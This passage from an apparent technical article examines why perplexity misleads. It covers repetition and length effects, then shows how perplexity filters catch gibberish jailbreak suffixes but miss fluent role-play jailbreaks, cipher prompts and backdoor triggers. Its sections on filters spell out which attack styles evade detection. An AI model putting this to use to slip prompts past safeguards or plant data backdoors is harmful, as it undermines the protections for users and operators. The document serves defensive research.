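A language model gives every sequence of tokens a probability. There is no volume to divide by, so the arguments about coordinates and thin regions don't apply directly. If someone renumbers the whole vocabulary, or applies any other one-to-one map $f$ to the texts, the stretching factor from the continuous formula disappears and each text keeps its probability:

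$$P_{f(X)}(f(x)) = P_X(x)$$

The effect in images also occurs with discrete probabilities instead of densities. PixelCNN assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible values of a colour, much as a language model does with tokens, and it still assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the decomposition into entropy and mismatch holds for discrete data. The typical-set argument does too, as in the coin-flip example.

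### Tokens and length

For text, the choice of units is the closest equivalent to a choice of coordinates. Perplexity is calculated from a text's total negative log-likelihood divided by its number of tokens, and that number depends on the tokenizer. The figures in this table are invented.

| Text | Total cost | Characters | Tokens | Perplexity | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 40 bits | 50 | 10 | 16 | 0.8 |
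| List of rare names | 60 bits | 50 | 20 | 8 | 1.2 |

The list of names is about a million times less probable than the sentence, yet its perplexity is half as high because the tokenizer splits it into twice as many tokens. Tokenizers tend to split rare words, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict from the first. Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens reverses the ranking. Still, changing the tokenizer can alter rankings much less than changing coordinates can for densities, because each token covers a limited number of characters, so no tokenizer could produce an arbitrary ranking.

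Unless the log-probability is divided by the number of tokens, length can decide the result. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on paragraph-long film reviews and tested it on reviews of one or two sentences. The summed log-probability gave an AUROC near 0, because the short reviews had fewer tokens and therefore higher sums. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, gave an AUROC of 0.969.

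In the extreme case, the most probable text is empty. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) looked for the German translation to which a model assigned the highest probability for each of 2,169 English sentences. Translation systems normally use beam search, which keeps only a few promising partial translations at each step and can miss the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne instead searched exhaustively, dropping a partial translation only when its probability fell below that of a complete one already found. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

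An empty translation can be the most probable one even if the model hardly ever produces it. Suppose the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to stopping immediately, which is a surprisal of about 10 bits, and a good translation has 40 tokens at 0.5 bits each. The good translation has a total surprisal of 20 bits, so the empty one is about 1,000 times more probable. The empty translation should then score best more often as sentences get longer, and it did so for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

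Dividing by length removed this bias. On the part of the test set where the search was feasible, the most probable translations were on average 26% too short without the division and 3% too long with it. The length-adjusted translations were still slightly worse than those from ordinary beam search, so Stahlberg and Byrne think the underlying fault in the model remains.

Averaging also tends to give short texts higher perplexities. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, scored 2,786 Wikipedia passages with GPT-2 Large. Most passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined. The model has little context for predicting the opening words of a text, and in a short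 text those words make up much of the average.

In a long text, the average can hide a wrong prediction, just as it can hide a short unusual passage in a prompt. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a version of this for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, under a common assumption about how they encode position. If such a model can copy an arbitrarily long string of bits with high confidence, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. Their tests compared a string of all zeros with one that ended in a single 1. As the strings grew, the model's predictions for the two converged, and so did the perplexities. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, showed the same trend with more noise.

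### A repeated passage

The following example is invented. A passage of ten tokens costs 5 bits per token, so its perplexity is $2^5 = 32$. Someone repeats it until there are ten copies. The model picks up the pattern, and each token in the nine later copies costs only 0.1 bits:

$$\frac{10 \times 5 + 90 \times 0.1}{100} = 0.59 \text{ bits per token}, \qquad 2^{0.59} \approx 1.5$$

The perplexity has fallen from 32 to about 1.5, although the text has become stranger. Even if the model predicted the later copies with certainty, the perplexity would be the tenth root of 32, or 1.41, so the first copy accounts for most of the remaining perplexity.

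Suppose that 100 tokens of ordinary text also have a negative log-probability of 5 bits each, or 500 bits in total. The total for the repeated text is 59 bits, so it is $2^{441}$ times as probable under the model as a typical ordinary text of the same length. The entropy account explains why. A source that draws ten tokens from the model and then repeats them nine times has an entropy of 50 bits, because only the first ten tokens vary. The other 9 bits are its mismatch with the model, which is far too small to make up for having 450 bits less entropy than ordinary text.

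The same numbers illustrate the typical-set view. There are roughly $2^{50}$ such repeated texts, each with a probability of about $2^{-59}$, so together they make up $2^{-9}$, or 1 in 512, of the model's output. This share is probably too high, since nothing in the first copy signals that a repetition is coming. If the first token of the second copy had a surprisal of 20 bits, the perplexity would still be only 1.7, but the model would produce such a text about once in 500 million samples. A small set of individually very probable texts is also the closest discrete counterpart of a thin region.

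### Repetition in real models

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured something close to this with GPT-2 Large. They gave the model the openings of web pages and compared its continuations with human ones.

| Continuation | Perplexity | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token at each step | 1.50 | 73.66% |
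| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling from the model | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Human text is far from the most probable text to a language model. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is inherent in language, because people avoid stating the obvious. They also found that the probability of a repeated phrase nearly always rose with each copy, even if the phrase was a random string of words.

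The last row also points to misfit. A perfect model would, on average, give its own random samples the same score as human text, but GPT-2's samples scored considerably worse. Holtzman and colleagues blame the tens of thousands of improbable tokens available at each step, which together receive too much probability. So both typicality and misfit contribute to GPT-2's results.

Wang, Deng and colleagues edited existing text, which is closer to the invented example. Repeating the last ten tokens of each Wikipedia passage 12 more times cut the average perplexity from 412 to 4.84, and no passage's perplexity rose. The added length accounts for some of the fall. A few passages with huge scores also dominate the averages. Repeating just the last token once lowered the average to 235, although perplexity rose for 70% of the passages.

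Later models behave similarly. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave the Pythia family of open models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and always took the most probable next token. The output fell into a loop in 82% of cases, and the probability of continuing the loop rose with each cycle. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B didn't match coherence, since highly repetitive answers could score well.

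The same thing happens when a program acts on a model's output. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that call software tools and see an error message when a call fails. After a second identical failure, the log-probability of making the same call again was 3.33 nats higher than after the first, making the call about 28 times as likely. After a third, it was 4.03 nats higher. Replacing the failed call in the transcript with a description of the failure lowered the log-probability by 13.22 nats, while an instruction not to repeat failed calls made almost no difference. The effect evidently depends much more on the exact tokens than on their meaning.

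The boost from repetition is also local. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a word up to 30 times and measured its probability at two positions. Directly after the block, the probability rose and levelled off at around 20 copies in the three models tested there. One clause later, adding more copies eventually lowered the probability in all 13 open models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of them, the average probability at this later position fell from 0.223 after three copies to 0.065 after 30. A repeated block's high score therefore comes from the copies themselves, and the text after it may not become more likely.

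### Copying and the misfit view

Image models can predict a pixel from its neighbours, and language models can use a similar shortcut by copying earlier text. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (Kantroo, Wagner and Machta, 2025) examines this copying in models of proteins, which are sequences of amino acids. ESM2, a transformer, predicts a hidden amino acid from those on both sides. Writing a sequence twice in a row lowered its perplexity to about 1, the lowest possible value, even for random sequences that no organism would make.

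They then also hid the matching position in the second copy, and ESM2's uncertainty returned. Hiding a different position didn't have this effect. When they put a different amino acid at the matching position, ESM2 usually predicted that one instead, even where it didn't suit the protein. This is good evidence that ESM2 looks up the answer in the second copy, because changing the supposed source changed the prediction.

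Entropy limits how low the perplexity of a repeated sequence can go, but how close a model gets to that limit depends on its architecture. A convolutional model reached near-certainty only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 amino acids. A model based on Mamba, an architecture that reads a sequence step by step and carries a running summary, never reached it, even with 32 copies of a very short unit. Its perplexity fell only gradually.

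Copying may not be a mistake, since after nine identical copies, a tenth is a reasonable guess. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in training data and loops in the output, and they greatly reduced the loops by randomly blocking attention to repeated words during training. Web text contains menus, licences and other boilerplate, so repetitive text lies within the support of the training data. This weakens the misfit view's main premise for general language models, because a perfect model of the web would also give some repetitive texts a high probability.

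Empty translations are a clearer case of misfit, since people rarely translate a sentence as nothing. The model's most likely translation was empty for 51.8% of sentences with the standard transformer and 25.8% with a larger, highly optimized one. Better image models, by contrast, did not close the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But training may leave some errors in place. Veličković and colleagues show that as a model becomes certain of the string it copies correctly, the training signal from the string it copies wrongly fades to zero.

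### Bacterial DNA

DNA is a useful intermediate case because it is a discrete sequence like text but has only four letters. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognize DNA from bacteria that were absent from a classifier's training data. This matters in medicine, where a classifier may confidently assign an unknown bacterium to a known class.

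The researchers split the bacteria by date of discovery. The familiar data came from ten classes discovered before 2011, the unfamiliar test data from 60 classes discovered after 2016, and the tuning data from another 60 discovered in between. They cut the genomes into pieces of 250 letters and trained an LSTM, an older kind of autoregressive network, on the familiar classes. Its likelihoods separated familiar from unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only 0.626.

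The likelihoods depended heavily on *GC-content*, the share of letters that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and related bacteria tend to have similar values. GC-content can distort a score even in a simple hypothetical model that learns only letter frequencies. If the model gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each and A and T 0.2 each, the negative log-likelihood is 1.74 bits for each G or C and 2.32 bits for each A or T. For a 250-letter piece, the total is then about 29 bits lower at 70% GC-content than at 50%, whatever species the piece comes from.

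To correct for this, Ren and colleagues divided the likelihood by that of a *background model*. They built it in three steps:

1. Take the familiar sequences and select each position at random with probability $\mu$, usually between 0.1 and 0.2.
2. Replace each selected letter with one of the other three, chosen at random.
3. Train a second model with the same architecture on the altered sequences, optionally with a penalty on large weights.

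The random changes break up the patterns that distinguish one group of bacteria from another but leave the overall composition nearly intact. If composition affects the likelihood equally under both models, its effect cancels in the ratio, though only approximately, because random replacement pulls GC-content towards one half. With $\mu = 0.1$, for example, a sequence's GC-content drops from 70% to about 67%.

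The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.732, and adding the weight penalty raised it to 0.755. The best group of classifiers in the comparison reached 0.695. Subtracting the variance across several generative models, which Choi and colleagues had reported as very successful on images, raised the AUROC only to 0.628.

On DNA, plain likelihood was weak but still better than chance at separating familiar from unfamiliar sequences. On images, it usually scored unfamiliar inputs higher than familiar ones. With PixelCNN++ models, the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The DNA result shows that a simple statistic can dominate the likelihood of discrete data, but not that unfamiliar sequences generally score higher than familiar ones.

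### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora and colleagues applied a similar distinction to English. They divide a text's features into *semantic* features, which help to predict the label in some classification task, and *background* features, which do not. If the two kinds are independent, the log-likelihood is a sum:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(\phi_s(x)) + \log p(\phi_b(x))$$

Here $\phi_s$ stands for the semantic features and $\phi_b$ for the background features. A *background shift* mainly changes features such as style or genre. A *semantic shift* changes the topic or meaning that the task is about, for example when a new class appears. Whether a change counts as background or semantic depends on the task. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift if the task is to judge whether a review is favourable, but a semantic shift if the task is to sort texts by subject.

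They tested two detectors on 14 pairs of datasets. The first was the perplexity of GPT-2 after further training on the familiar texts in each pair. The second was a classifier's confidence in its most probable label, with low confidence taken as a sign that a text was unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for some of the pairs. Yelp contains reviews of businesses. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

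| Trained on | Unfamiliar text | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Yelp | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Yelp | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| MNLI | SNLI | Background | 0.757 | 0.561 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| News, 5 categories | News, 36 others | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
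| DBpedia, 4 classes | DBpedia, 10 others | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts and worse on both semantic ones. Two pairs are little evidence for the semantic result, but a simulation supports it. Arora and colleagues drew artificial data from Gaussians with 40 semantic and 160 background features, so they could use the true density and the best possible classifier. The classifier was still generally better at detecting semantic shifts, so poor fit can't be the only reason likelihood misses a change of meaning. A few informative features contribute little to a sum over 200, just as a few telling words contribute little to the score of a whole text.

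### Where text has shown a reversal

None of the 14 pairs had an AUROC below 0.5 for perplexity, and neither did any of 20 further comparisons between five genres in MNLI, where the scores ranged from 0.606 to 0.927. So the result for CIFAR-10 and SVHN did not recur in these comparisons between collections of natural text.

Artificial test sets did show this effect. Arora and colleagues used the GPT-2 trained on MNLI to score several variants of MNLI that researchers had built to expose weaknesses in classifiers.

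| Altered text | AUROC from perplexity |
|---|---|
| Second sentence nearly repeats the first, with one word swapped for its opposite | 0.045 |
| "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 |
| Sentence pairs about numbers, with much overlap | 0.275 |

The first result is as extreme as Glow's result on house numbers. Arora and colleagues attribute all three to repetition, and they warn that an attacker could use repetition against any detector based on a language model. This is the closest match in text to the image experiments, but GPT-2 had already learned from a large collection of web pages, whereas the image models had seen only the familiar data. The unfamiliar texts were also constructed deliberately, unlike the photographs of house numbers.

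Entropy may also matter for natural text. A model trained on SNLI, which is mostly short descriptions of everyday scenes, detected the more varied MNLI with an AUROC of 0.967, but the score was 0.757 when the datasets were swapped. The entropy account predicts a difference in this direction, although Arora and colleagues did not measure the entropies, and other differences between the datasets could explain the gap.

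Text from a different source can also have low perplexity without being repetitive. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used the original GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of personal narratives and of rewrites by newer language models. The average was 22.8 for the human originals, 17.7 for rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The rewrites scored lower even though GPT-2 dates from 2019 and can't have been trained on these models' output. The originals were not GPT-2's own training data, so this isn't a full counterpart of the image experiment. It is closer to the case of fluent, ordinary text that a perplexity filter isn't meant to stop.

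A low perplexity doesn't show that the model has seen the text. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, collected 4,701 six-token runs that Pythia-6.9B had generated with a probability of at least 0.9 for every token. Only 41% of the runs appeared word for word in the training data. The true share may be higher, because the search index used a different tokenizer and could have missed some matches.

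These measurements of repetition come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters. There is much less evidence for the largest commercial models. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents one case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro fell into a loop inside a programming tool, and describes such failures as uncommon. A frontier model can reasonably be expected to give a low perplexity to a passage repeated ten times, because a repeated pattern usually continues. It is much more speculative to infer that the model would assign a natural collection of unfamiliar text a higher likelihood than its own training data. The direct test would be to train one model from scratch on varied prose and another on simple children's stories, then score each collection with both models.

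## Perplexity filters against adversarial prompts

In 2023, researchers published a program that generates *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. The program adds a string of characters to a harmful request, and the string usually looks like gibberish. Two teams soon proposed using a language model to spot such strings by their high perplexity.

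Perplexity filters flag improbable text, so they would miss strange text with a low perplexity. Their main weakness, though, is that many harmful prompts are ordinary, well-written English, which also tends to have a low perplexity.

### How the filter works

An operator has to choose a scoring model, the stretch of text to score, and a threshold. The scoring model can be the model that the filter protects or a separate one. Using the protected model adds little computation, because it already computes the probabilities when it reads the prompt. A separate small model works with any protected model, but it takes time to run. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a filter based on GPT-2 Large, gives an average of 115 milliseconds per prompt on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU. If the scoring server fails, this filter lets every prompt through without returning an error.

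The simplest score is the perplexity of the whole prompt, but averaging can hide a short strange passage. For example, a prompt with 100 ordinary tokens at 4 bits each and 10 strange ones at 12 bits each averages about 4.7 bits per token, close to the 4 bits of the ordinary tokens alone.

| Text scored | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 ordinary tokens | 4 | 16 |
| The whole prompt | 4.73 | 26 |
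| A 20-token window containing all 10 strange tokens | 8 | 256 |
| A 10-token window containing only the strange tokens | 12 | 4,096 |

Many ordinary prompts have a perplexity of 26, so a filter could not block this one without blocking them too. With 1,000 ordinary tokens, the whole prompt's perplexity would be only 17. A windowed filter therefore scores each stretch of $w$ tokens separately and keeps the worst result:

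$$s_w(x) = \max_j \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=j}^{j+w-1} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The filter flags the prompt if $s_w(x)$ exceeds $\log_2\tau$, where $\tau$ is the perplexity threshold. Some filters cut the prompt into consecutive blocks instead of moving the window one token at a time. If a boundary falls in the middle of the strange passage, the 10-token blocks on either side each contain five strange tokens and five ordinary ones, and the highest perplexity drops from 4,096 to 256.

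Studies disagree about the best window length. Jain and colleagues, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that 10 tokens worked best on average. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* found that 20 worked best. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, found that 20 tokens did consistently worse than shorter windows, and that the best length was 1, 10 or 15 depending on the model. The best length presumably depends on how long the strange passages are, which an operator can't know in advance.

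Windows also give long prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each window of ordinary text had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt with 100 windows would have a 9.5% chance of being blocked.

An operator can set the threshold using either ordinary prompts or known attacks. The Gemini tests used ordinary prompts, with a threshold that flagged at most about 1% of harmless emails. NVIDIA used 50 machine-generated attacks and set its default threshold at their second-lowest perplexity, 1,845.65, so the filter catches 49 of the 50 by construction. That result is weak evidence of how well the filter would catch new attacks.

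### The first two studies

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to score 1,407 prompts they generated with the new attack program, 79 jailbreaks written by people and, for comparison, about 175,000 ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts included questions, instructions, requests for code and messages people sent to GPT-4. Two-thirds of them came from a single collection of instructions, so the mix was not typical of what users send to a chatbot.

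Nearly 90% of the machine-generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these ordinary prompts were very short, while the attacks were fairly long because each contained a complete request and a long added string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and the number of tokens, so it could learn that high perplexity is more suspicious in a long prompt than in a short one.

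They compared the methods by $F_2$ score, which counts a missed attack as four times as bad as a false alarm:

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms.

| Method | $F_2$, all attacks | $F_2$, machine-generated attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
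| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, so its score of 99.1% implies at most one false alarm among the roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts. By the same formula, the threshold of 400 could have raised up to about 270 false alarms. That is 1% of ordinary prompts, but it is also three false alarms for every four attacks in the test set, and attacks are likely to be much rarer in real use.

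The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. Their perplexities were similar to those of ordinary text, and Alon and Kamfonas stated that their method doesn't work on such prompts.

Jain and colleagues tested whole-prompt and windowed filters on five open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They set each threshold at the highest score among the plain harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset. The whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of the machine-generated attacks on any model, and the windowed filter let through none.

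Jain and colleagues then ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. The whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6.3% on average, and the windowed one 8.9%. The rate varied a lot between models; for the windowed filter, it was 2.5% with ChatGLM and 16.2% with Guanaco. They called perplexity filtering "heavy-handed" and said that dropping so many harmless requests would be untenable. They suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

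### The case for filtering

A perplexity filter can work very well on the attacks it was designed for. At its default threshold, NVIDIA's filter flagged only 0.04% of the ordinary prompts in the company's test data. It scores the beginning and end of a prompt separately and ignores prompts of 20 words or fewer, which excludes many of the short messages that Alon and Kamfonas had trouble with.

The Gemini tests covered attacks hidden in emails that the model reads on a user's behalf. One of the three attack methods produced gibberish. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the filter caught 75% of those attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a separate comparison of window lengths, the 20-token window caught 81% with no false positives. The ordinary emails in these tests were spam, so the false positive rate on normal correspondence could differ.

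Defenders also argue that a filter makes attacks harder. Jain and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the filter and tries to keep perplexity low. With the tools available in 2023, the attack lost most of its effectiveness before it could reliably pass the filter. Even when it worked about as well as a plain harmful request, only 20% of its prompts passed the windowed filter. They pointed out that such attacks already needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers, so even a defence that only increases the computation needed has some value.

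That difficulty did not last. Alshaalan and Rodrigues assembled 1,012 attacks from five automated methods, including newer ones that aim for readable text, and paired them with 1,012 ordinary prompts chosen to match the perplexities of the more fluent attacks. Across six open models, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. The matching guarantees this result, so we can't use it to predict how the filter would do on real traffic. But the matching does show that ordinary prompts with the same perplexities as fluent attacks are easy to find.

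Windowed perplexity did better, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.91 for the best window on each model, so short improbable stretches were still present in many of these attacks. But it also flagged many harmless prompts. With LLaMA-2-7B, at the thresholds that gave the best balance, 34% to 45% of the flagged prompts were harmless, depending on the window length. Half the prompts in this test were attacks, so the harmless share would be far higher in normal use, where attacks are rarer.

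### What gets through

The other two attack methods in the Gemini tests produced readable text, and the perplexity filter caught none of their attacks on either model. Without a defence, they succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Flash in 98% and 82% of trials.

*Breaking the Assumptions*, the 2026 audit of defences, tested jailbreaks written in ordinary language, such as role-play scenarios and hypothetical questions. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They applied a perplexity detector with a 10-token window at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The detector flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

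They call this a deployment failure rather than a design failure, because the detector was built for a different kind of attack. That seems fair. Alon and Kamfonas had reported the same weakness three years earlier, so an operator who relies on perplexity alone to stop jailbreaks is ignoring a published warning.

The 3,000 figure comes from the same 100 prompts, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The audit also included no gibberish attacks to confirm that the detector worked, and a badly configured detector would have given the same result. Still, the finding agrees with the Gemini tests and with the 23 jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas's filter missed, so there is little reason to doubt it.

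The audit goes further and describes the detection boundary as inverted, with jailbreaks having perplexities at or below the range of ordinary prompts. Its prompt collection contained only jailbreaks, so the detector's failure to flag them doesn't show how they compare with ordinary prompts. The claim is still plausible, because hand-written jailbreaks are often long, and longer texts tend to have lower perplexities.

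Some text that looks like gibberish to a person also gets through. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) compared about 20,000 ordinary prompts with versions in simple ciphers and encodings, and found that perplexity alone did not separate them clearly. Part of the reason may be how tokenizers split text, since spreading a text over more tokens can lower its perplexity. In one of their examples, a passage took 128 tokens in English and 294 in cipher.

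### Two different failures

A fluent jailbreak and a picture of a house number can both get a high likelihood, but for different reasons. The house number is unfamiliar to the CIFAR-10 model and scores well largely because it is simple. A language model's training data includes a great deal of fiction, dialogue and instructions, so a jailbreak written as a role-play request in good English is familiar, and the model correctly assigns it a high likelihood.

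A better language model would not solve the problem. On the misfit view, a perfect image model would reject house numbers. But even a perfect model of human writing would give a well-written harmful request low perplexity, because people write such sentences. Improving the scoring model could even lower the perplexity of fluent attacks, since a better model usually predicts fluent text more accurately.

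Correcting for simplicity, which helped with house numbers, would help little here, because a harmful request need not be simpler or more repetitive than a harmless one. For example, "Write an email asking staff to reset their passwords" could come from an IT department or from a criminal, and any score computed from the text alone would be the same in both cases.

Even when the text reveals the purpose, the evidence may lie in one or two words. Changing "repair" to "sabotage" in a long technical question could change whether a model should answer, yet both words may be about equally probable in that position. Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity had trouble detecting changes of meaning in harmless text.

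Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold so that every plain harmful request in AdvBench would pass. The filter was supposed to detect the strange string added to a request, while the protected model's own training was supposed to deal with the request itself. This division makes sense, but it leaves nothing to stop a fluent prompt that gets past the model's training.

### Does strangely simple text matter in practice?

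Strange-looking repetitive text can pass a perplexity filter, but the studies of prompt filters offer only a little evidence on whether this matters.

Alon and Kamfonas found one example by accident. Their attack program starts with a string of 20 exclamation marks, and some of the prompts it saved still ended with this string. These prompts all had a perplexity below 18, far lower than that of the other machine-generated prompts. They looked odd and would have passed any of the thresholds, but they did not jailbreak the model in testing. The researchers treated them as leftovers and did not count them as attacks.

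NVIDIA includes a second rule that flags long prompts with low perplexity. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. A prompt with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 100, so the rule flags it. If its perplexity were 200, it would score 10 and pass. In NVIDIA's data, the median score was 47.3 for jailbreaks and 2.4 for other prompts.

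The rule caught 31% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.4% of other prompts. Many of the false alarms were long instructions like those developers write to configure a chatbot, and some were mislabelled in the dataset. The rule's partial success shows that many known jailbreaks are long and fluent. It doesn't show that they are unusually repetitive, and length alone could account for much of the difference.

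There is good evidence that ordinary fluent text defeats perplexity filters, but these studies don't show that unusually simple text does so in practice. An attacker who can write a clear sentence has no obvious need for unusually simple text. Surrounding a strange string with repetitive text would also help less against a windowed filter, which scores a prompt by its highest-perplexity window.

### False alarms

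Ordinary prompts can have high perplexities for many reasons. Alon and Kamfonas found high scores for computer code, mathematics, misspelled English, unusual symbols and text in other languages, particularly in short messages. Single-word messages such as "ok", "thanks" and "continue" got no valid score. They make sense in a conversation, but the filter processed each one without the messages before it. NVIDIA warns that its filter is meant only for English and will raise significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code.

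A perplexity filter's results depend on which model scores the text. GPT-2 learned mainly from English web pages, so it predicts most other languages poorly. A model trained on more languages should do better, but rare languages will probably still have higher perplexity than English.

An average false positive rate can hide how unevenly these errors fall. Suppose 2% of ordinary prompts are in a language that the scoring model handles badly, and the filter blocks half of them and none of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is only 1%, but the rate for people writing in that language is 50%.

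When attacks are rare, a filter's errors are a problem even if they are spread evenly. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts. A million prompts contain 100 attacks, of which the filter catches 90. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 ordinary prompts, so fewer than one in 100 flagged prompts is an attack.

The next table repeats the calculation with false positive rates from different tests, keeping the same assumptions about attacks. The last rate comes from *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), in which a perplexity filter correctly passed 88% of ordinary prompts. A guard model, a language model trained to judge whether text is safe, passed 98%.

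| Source of the rate | False positive rate | False alarms per million prompts | Alarms for each real attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's test data | 0.04% | 400 | 5 |
| Threshold in the Gemini tests | 1% | 10,000 | 112 |
| Jain and colleagues, windowed filter | 8.9% | 89,000 | 990 |
| *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* | 12% | 120,000 | 1,330 |

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one ordinary prompt in 11,000. Of these filters, only the classifier that Alon and Kamfonas trained on perplexity and length came close to that. Its apparent rate of about one in 26,000 comes from a test on the same mix of datasets it learned from.

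The result also depends on how common attacks are. Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite logs from real chatbots in which 3% to 10% of inputs were toxic or unsafe. If 3% of prompts were attacks and the filter still caught 90% of them, a million prompts would produce 27,000 real alarms and 9,700 false ones, which is much more manageable. But toxic messages are not necessarily jailbreaks, and many are probably fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter, so the share of prompts that contain machine-generated gibberish could be far smaller.

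A false alarm does less harm if it leads to a second check instead of a block. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested windowed perplexity as a way to decide which prompts to send to a guard model. The guard models took about half a second per prompt, so skipping harmless prompts would save time. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, the perplexity step saved 18% of the calls to one guard model and 14% of the calls to another at the settings tested. The test deliberately used harmless prompts with unusually high perplexity, so the savings might be greater with normal traffic.

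## Perplexity filters against poisoned data

Poisoned data can affect everyone who uses a model, whereas an adversarial prompt affects one conversation. Attackers often use poisoned data to create a *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular word, phrase or other feature, called the *trigger*, and then does what the attacker intended. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so a compromised model can pass them.

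Developers can apply a perplexity filter at three points. One is before *pretraining*, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. At that scale the filter must use little compute, and nobody can check all its decisions by hand, since flagging 1% of a billion pages would leave ten million to read.

Perplexity filters can also be applied before *fine-tuning*, a later stage of training on a much smaller set of examples. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) point out in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* that each example in such a set has a disproportionate effect on the model, so a few bad ones matter more.

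The last place to apply a filter is at retrieval. Many systems search a database for relevant texts and add them to the prompt before the model answers. A poisoned text in the database can then change an answer even if the model was never trained on it. The filter has to work while the user waits, but if it removes a good text by mistake, the system can often use another.

### Deleting one word at a time

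An early defence looked for single words that didn't fit. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, noticed that nearly all attacks on text classifiers at the time inserted a word or sentence unrelated to the text around it. Their method cleans an input before a possibly compromised model reads it:

1. Calculate the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole sentence with GPT-2.
2. Delete one word, calculate the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains, and put the word back. Repeat this for every word.
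3. Give each word the suspicion score $f_i = p_0 - p_i$, which is the fall in perplexity when that word goes.
4. Delete every word whose score exceeds a threshold, and pass the rest of the sentence to the model.

They set the threshold as low as they could without reducing the model's accuracy on clean validation data. One of their examples is "I really love cf this 3D movie", in which "cf" is the trigger. The perplexities in this table are invented.

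| Word deleted | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
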